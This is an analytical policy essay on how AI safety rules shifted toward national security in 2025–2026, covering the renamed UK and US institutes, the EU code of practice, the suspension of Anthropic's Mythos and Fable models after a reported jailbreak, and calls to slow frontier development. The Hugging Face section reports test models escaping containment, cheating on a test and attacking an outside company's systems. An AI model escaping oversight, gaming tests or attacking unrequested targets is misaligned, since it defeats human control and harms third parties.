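Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and rules out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said the institute's work would not change.

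That was not quite true, because the institute's 2023 founding plan had included tests for biased outputs and discrimination, though bias had never been its main work. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He added that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control stayed on the institute's agenda.

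The institute therefore dropped discrimination from its work and did more on other harms, with a new team to study criminal misuse. This did not loosen any limit on releasing models, since the institute had never had the power to stop a release. But the public lost the prospect of having skilled testers with early access to frontier models look for discrimination.

Ministers gave economic growth as one reason for the change. They expected a stronger institute to raise public confidence, which would lead more businesses to use AI. But they could have pursued that aim without dropping bias from the institute's work, and bias worries many of the people whose confidence they wanted. A more likely reason for dropping it is that the American vice president, JD Vance, had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that week, and his government regarded much work on bias as left-wing politics.

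Four months later the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" makes it easy to leave out dangers nobody has yet seen, such as a model permanently escaping human control, although the listed risks are only examples and the centre could still include others. The centre also has competing mandates, since it tests American models, serves as the industry's main contact in government, and defends American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

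Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, MacKenzie argues in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission survived under the new name. The centre later signed agreements with frontier developers, in 2026, to test their models before release, which partly supports this reading.

The European Union also shortened its list of priority harms, without renaming anything. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. But the July 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the Act's systemic-risk duties, names only four risks that every such developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first draft also included large-scale discrimination. The final version requires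 developers to consider wider harms, including harm to fundamental rights, but allows them to conclude that their models pose no such systemic risk.

One explanation, which has little to do with security, is that some risks are easier to test for than others. Testers can ask a model to find a software flaw, whereas discrimination depends heavily on how a bank or an employer uses the model.

| Harm | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | UK institute, 2025 | US centre, 2025 | US order, June 2026 |
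|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | Not named | Only foreign influence through rivals' systems | No |
| Discrimination | Yes | If the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | No | Ruled out | Not named | No |

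A short list of risks for frontier models does less harm where another law covers the other risks. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to discrimination in hiring and lending, though not until December 2027. The United States has older civil-rights laws but no general AI law, so if the frontier rules omit a harm, perhaps nobody who can examine the model will check for it.

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the narrowest list. It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber abilities alone, so it would exclude a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but had weak cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift from making AI safe, for example by aligning it with human values,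 to protecting AI systems from attack.

### Whose safety counts

In securitization theory, the referent object is the thing that has to survive. When it is the nation, harm to foreigners matters less, and harm to citizens may also matter less if it does not threaten the state.

The clearest example is the export-control directive that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As written, the order was poorly suited to the danger of hacking, because American criminals could lawfully have kept using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

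Security framing also affects who gets protection first. When Anthropic finished the first Mythos model in April 2026, it judged its hacking skills too dangerous for a public release. It gave access to 12 large technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more American software firms, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This probably protected far more people than those companies employ, because their software is widely used. The June order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, but it makes no similar provision for hospitals in countries such as Kenya.

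Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the approach strengthens intelligence agencies and a handful of companies while keeping everyone else uninformed. It adds that few foreign businesses will want to depend on a model that Washington can switch off overnight.

The same question arises for people on a battlefield. When Britain announced that its renamed institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to the weaknesses of frontier models in military use. Two researchers at the AI Now Institute have developed that concern into a general argument.

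### Does talk of a race lower safety standards for military AI?

Khlaaf and West argue that developers and officials have weakened safety standards for military systems by presenting AI as a race with China, and that this will leave the United States less secure. Some of the argument's premises are much better supported than others.

Starr, the nuclear engineer, thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should choose how much of it to accept. He also thought that autocracies and armed forces tend to count harm to the state and neglect harm to individuals. Khlaaf and West believe that the United States followed Starr's principle for nuclear power even during the Cold War, but has abandoned it for AI.

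Starr worked for the electricity industry, and the nuclear regulator had no safety goals until decades after the first commercial reactors. The record on weapons was worse. Nuclear tests in Nevada exposed soldiers and nearby residents to fallout, and Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until 1990. These facts weaken the view that nuclear risks were managed carefully, but they support the claim that a government in an arms race will accept harm to its own people.

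Khlaaf and West's next premise is that no public body has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, so the companies decide. This was largely true when their paper appeared in 2025, but a dispute in early 2026 complicates it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. Khlaaf and West want both public control and strict standards, but here the company wanted stricter limits than the government did.

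They then have to show that talk of a race lowers standards. They show convincingly that people use the race to argue for speed, but their evidence that it lowered any particular standard is thin. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to assess generative AI. It ended in late 2024 and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation, whose testing methods the Pentagon has described only vaguely. Those methods may be weaker than the old ones, but the descriptions are too vague to establish that. The Pentagon's formal standard for system safety, which sets thresholds for acceptable risk, remained in place. If safety slipped, the problem was probably in how people applied that standard, as it was with the 737 MAX.

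Khlaaf and West are most persuasive about vocabulary. In older industries, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers can attach numbers to it. For example, a protective system with the strictest of the four usual ratings may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies now use the same term for arguments that a general-purpose model will not cause a catastrophe, but these arguments don't include such a number or specify a use. An officer who hears that a model has a safety case may wrongly assume it meets the old standard.

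But tests of a model's abilities help show whether it could help an attacker. A military buyer needs to know that as well as how often the model would misidentify a target. Khlaaf and West called the dangerous abilities that AI companies worry about "speculative". Within about a year, Mythos was finding unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, so it was right to test for such abilities.

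The paper uses Gaza to illustrate the consequences of weak standards. Israeli forces used AI to transcribe intercepted calls, despite its poor accuracy in Arabic, and to recommend targets. One algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. If these descriptions are accurate, the tools were badly unsuited to decisions about whom to kill. But Israel was fighting a war, not racing China, so the case shows that an army in a hurry for any reason may accept crude tools.

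Khlaaf and West also refuse to judge AI against human performance, arguing that machines fail in different and less predictable ways. They are right that this makes a simple comparison of error rates misleading, since one fault can repeat across thousands of decisions. But a commander who has to choose between a program and an exhausted analyst still needs some way to compare them.

Finally, they expect low military standards to spread to civilian systems such as power grids and policing, because the two sectors borrow from each other. They give no example of this happening. They also expect unreliable AI to weaken the country that uses it. This is plausible, but it gives a government that wants to win a good reason to test carefully. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier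 models faster and to make sure the models are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This is weak evidence against the idea that race rhetoric always pushes safety aside, because a requirement to be reliable means little until someone decides how many errors are acceptable.

### Mythos and the June directive

Outside the armed forces, treating AI as a security matter did more to tighten limits in 2026 than any promise of safety had. In April, Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos in coordination with security agencies. When the White House then began to intervene in decisions about the model, it had no specific legal authority or written threshold, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out.

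The order of 2 June supplied part of a capability threshold, which the state laws lack. It directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to decide what level of cyber ability makes a model "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. But the tests are classified, participation is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement.

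A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it suitable for general use. On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 the next afternoon, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Both sides agree on this outline but disagree about the warning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both versions. An official said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or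 withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company denied that Amodei had been unreachable at a wellness retreat, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The accounts may be more compatible than they seem if the company took the early conversations for a technical discussion while officials thought they were giving a last warning.

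They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not chosen at random, but the government has published nothing to contradict her.

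An official told Axios that other models did not worry the administration because they were less capable than Mythos. This helps explain why Anthropic and the government disagreed about the jailbreak. Anthropic judged it by what it had yielded so far, while officials seem to have judged it by what it might yield next. On the officials' view, a small hole in the safeguards of a very capable model is more serious than a large hole in those of a weak one. That view is reasonable, but nobody had told Anthropic that it was the standard, and the company doubts that any developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

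The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling out a company it already disliked. Hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. But it may have affected how harshly officials acted.

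The legal basis was as unusual as the speed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The letter treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, but the department had taken the opposite view of remote software in three published opinions, and Congress was considering a bill to grant that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The episode is close to what securitization theory predicts, because the government used a threat to national security to justify a measure that would have been hard to defend as ordinary regulation.

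The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. It withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation that his officials had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models. He didn't say how large the remaining risk was or what level would have been too high.

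### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government now runs a licensing system without admitting it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) notes that the framework for the "voluntary" tests is still secret. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, or whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

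His August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government showed in June that it could take a model off the market. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration reportedly approved a general release. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will feel obliged to comply with the government's next request.

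CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the opposing view, finding that the June order revealed little appetite to regulate a booming industry. That is a fair reading of the order, but it describes what the government did ten days later much less well. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which is effectively a licensing requirement.

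Conner is therefore right about the effect, at least for the summer of 2026. "Licensing" may even be too generous a word, because a company that applies for a licence can usually read the standard, expect an answer by a set date, and appeal a refusal. Without those protections, officials can be strict with one company and lenient with another. Conner worries that a president could delay a critic's model while approving one from a firm in which his family had invested. Conner wants Congress to create a power to restrict dangerous models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for much the same on the night it withdrew its models.

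This was a large change in risk tolerance. Trump had begun his term by revoking Biden's reporting rule, but eighteen months later his administration was deciding when two of the world's leading AI companies could sell their best products.

### Winning the race

In May 2026 the promise of American leadership had worked against the testing order. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks had telephoned him that morning and passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and let China catch up. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

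The order was delayed by 12 days and seems to have become weaker in that time. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had seen a leaked draft, discuss a 90-day review, while the final text allows up to 30 days. If the shorter period was a concession to the race, it is a clear case of loosening, even though participation was voluntary. There was also a practical argument for a shorter review. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took the full time allowed, government testers would be reviewing about six models at once under a 90-day rule and about two under a 30-day rule.

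Within a month, the same president weakened a mild security measure to protect America's lead and approved of a drastic one that endangered it. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, repeated the argument that had worked in May, warning that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs.

Officials had changed their view of where the danger lay. When the fear is that China will build better AI, every delay seems to help China, and security becomes another argument for growth. But if the threat is that a criminal or a spy will use an American model to attack an American bank, security is a reason to hold the model back, whatever the economic cost. The slogan "winning the race" obscures this difference because it implies both prosperity and protection. The June order does the same when it describes cybersecurity work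 that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance".

Security and growth fit together easily when security measures place little burden on developers. The government can repair its own networks, test Chinese models for hidden flaws, or help American laboratories prevent theft without delaying products. Security may also help growth directly. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that large companies might hesitate to use the latest models if they can't tell how risky those models are. Kyle argued similarly in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that Britain could have none of the promised prosperity unless it reduced the risks.

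The conflict appears when a review would delay an American model, and a vivid threat then seems to matter more than a general one. Amazon's report concerned a particular model that hundreds of millions of people could already use, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was worried about attacks on the financial system. No comparable report has made discrimination or slower harms feel like an emergency. Treating AI as a security matter can therefore make a government much stricter about hacking without changing its tolerance of other risks.

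Because the NSA's cyber tests are classified, outsiders may also be unable to tell how strict the testing remains. If developers persuaded officials that the threshold for a covered model was slowing the country's growth, the agency could raise it, and people outside the government and the companies might not know.

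## When have governments tightened limits despite promises of growth?

By autumn 2026 the economic case for AI looked strong. Spending on data centres was lifting American growth figures, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, with hopes of a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same months, senators, AI researchers, company heads and the head of the United Nations pressed for stricter limits.

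Most of this pressure consisted of demands that others act or statements of what people believed or intended, but only a rule change creates an enforceable duty.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Stan reports that they were trying to cheat on the test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a large group of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but it was the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems, so loss of control was no longer purely hypothetical.

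The White House at first monitored the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That protects evidence for a possible court case, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI or anyone else may test.

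On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report. Two days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, complaining that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Coxon, so the break-in probably wasn't the only reason they acted.

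Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on another bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A further draft would have given AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

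None of these became law before the November elections. The Senate blocked a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, in mid-September (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By the end of the month, talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection then stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

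These failures are weak evidence that growth outweighed safety. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so nobody learned how a majority would have voted. There was also little time. Two weeks earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had described the chance to act before the elections as essentially gone. Congress has also been slow to promote AI. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little about it.

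The main federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Basu (2026) presents it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as Washington's answer to a run of AI safety failures. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. But Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

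That same morning, Trump had promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. The accord let him respond to the incidents without giving up any of the promised growth, because the companies would decide how much delay the audits caused.

California's governor went a little further by ordering a study of a kill switch, though the legislature has not acted on it. The European Commission used its new enforcement powers to question OpenAI, but the EU had set the start date for those powers two years before the break-in. It may be too early to expect new laws, although Congress took only five months to amend the aviation agency's mission after the ValuJet crash.

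### Public opinion

In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, 64% of Americans held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

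It is hard to infer from these answers how much risk people would accept. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", and so could someone who put it at 50%. A legislator cannot tell from the answer "too fast" how much growth the respondent would give up for a slower pace, or which models a law should cover.

Public worry also began long before the events of 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, when Biden created his reporting rule, and 50% were in 2025, after Trump revoked it. Such a small change in opinion can't explain why the rule was created and then revoked.

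Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. AI rules don't follow this regional split. The EU has binding duties for frontier models, but the US government has no such law and Britain has delayed one. In Asia, South Korea has a compute threshold but Japan doesn't.

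The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws fits public opinion better than any other vote, but many senators wanted to protect their own states' powers, whatever they thought of AI. Voters can also worry about AI and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. No good evidence so far shows that AI safety has decided a federal race. Such a result would give legislators a much stronger reason to act than a poll would.

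### Calls from inside the industry

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked Washington to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of AI would need, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the request into rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for building stronger models, compared with 50% at the start of Gan's model. Another option would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

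Lifland and colleagues consider a risk threshold the best option in principle, such as a limit of 1% a month on the existential risk that companies create, as estimated by outside assessors. This limit is about as lenient as the ceiling in Gan's companion paper. They concede that risk estimates are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the system. They answer the objection that China would overtake a slower America by arguing that Chinese companies would have less advanced American work to copy or steal.

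Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had moved in the same direction. In June, after Mythos had shown what frontier models could do to computer security, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory testing and audits modelled on aviation, with the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. But he wanted looser limits on some of AI's benefits, because he worried that drug regulators would be too slow to approve medicines it might discover.

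On 12 September he went further and called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, citing the Hugging Face break-in and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, shared limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the first and has since begun working with some evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, though Amodei still opposes a pause.

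Amodei himself promises large gains, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, but a delay can be worthwhile even with gains that large. With growth of 10% a year and a year of life worth six years of consumption, Jones's rule makes a one-year delay about as bad as a 1.7% chance of extinction. If AI would also halve a yearly death rate of 1%, an additional 0.5% of people would die during the delay. Slowing down for a year would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the total risk of extinction by more than about 2.2 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 10%, the delay would have to remove a little over a fifth of it.

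Europe's AI Act already requires some of what Amodei wants. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that developers there have had to test their most capable models and report serious incidents since August 2025, and that Amodei's September essay never mentions these requirements. But the Act does not include the most ambitious part of his plan, a limit on how fast companies may improve their models.

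### Would strict rules protect the leading companies?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation to burden their competitors, a charge that Amodei acknowledges. Testing does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If outside testing cost $10 million per model, a company earning $50 billion a year would spend 0.02% of its revenue to test one model, and a company earning $100 million would spend 10%. The revenue thresholds in the American state laws avoid most of this problem.

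A speed limit could also help the leading company by lengthening its lead. Suppose it is ten points ahead on some measure of ability and every company gains ten points a month. Its closest rival is one month behind. If a law halves every company's speed, that rival is two months behind. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A ceiling on ability would shrink the lead, because the others could catch up after the leader reached it.

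Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also doubt the danger, and the magazine notes that such warnings can look like business strategy. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of sincerity because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

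Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative proposal that accompanied the June essay, asks for independent evaluation and for a federal law that overrides state laws only on the safety matters it covers. The company would benefit from one set of rules, which is a reason for somebody other than Anthropic to choose the evaluators and the standard, though not a reason to reject outside evaluation.

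### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", which each signatory can judge for itself, and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Less than two years earlier, France had asked the EU to revisit its compute threshold, so its signature doesn't show that it would accept a stricter one.

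Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot order them to. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. Governments had already missed the target they set in Seoul for proposing risk thresholds.

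In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a White House effort to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This smaller step may have been the most practical international one. A hotline would not limit anyone's models, but it could help contain an accident.

### What best predicts a changed rule?

| Event in 2026 | Kind | What lay behind it | Enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Statement | A run of incidents | None |
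| Pacing the Frontier letter | Demand | Employees' concern | None |
| Paris Call | Statement | Governments and companies | None |
| UN request | Demand | The secretary-general | None |
| Suspension of two Anthropic models | Changed rule, for 18 days | Amazon's warning | Keep the models from foreign nationals |
| Illinois audit law | Changed rule | Concern about frontier models, with Anthropic's support | Yearly outside audits from 2028 |
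| EU enforcement powers | Changed rule | A timetable set in 2024 | Give the AI Office information and access |
| EU ban on sexual images made without consent | Changed rule | Public anger over such images | Keep such systems off the market |

Public opinion is the worst predictor of the three, because it hardly changed while American rules became looser and then stricter. Industry support is a better predictor. Anthropic backed the bills in California, New York and Illinois that became law, while Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which much of the industry had fought. The Illinois law cannot have been a response to the Hugging Face break-in, since Amodei's June essay already lists it among the laws Anthropic had helped pass.

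But companies may support a bill because it is mild or likely to pass anyway, and California and New York had both weakened their bills. Support from company heads is also not enough to get a law passed. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, but Congress still passed nothing.

Incidents seem to change rules fastest when they involve a particular model or identifiable victims, and when officials can act without starting a new law. The Commerce Department used existing export-control powers to suspend Anthropic's models, over the company's objections, a day after Amazon's warning. The EU was already amending the AI Act when anger grew over sexual images made with Grok and similar tools, so lawmakers could add a ban to the amendments. The Hugging Face break-in met neither condition in the United States, because its victim was a company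 that suffered little lasting damage and no federal agency had a clear power to restrict such tests.

Promises of growth are also more likely to sway a government that needs a new law before it can act. Legislation takes months, during which companies can warn about jobs, investment and China, whereas Anthropic had only hours to argue in June. The European Commission can now restrict a dangerous model on its market without another vote, but an American official would still have to find an older law that fits to do the same.
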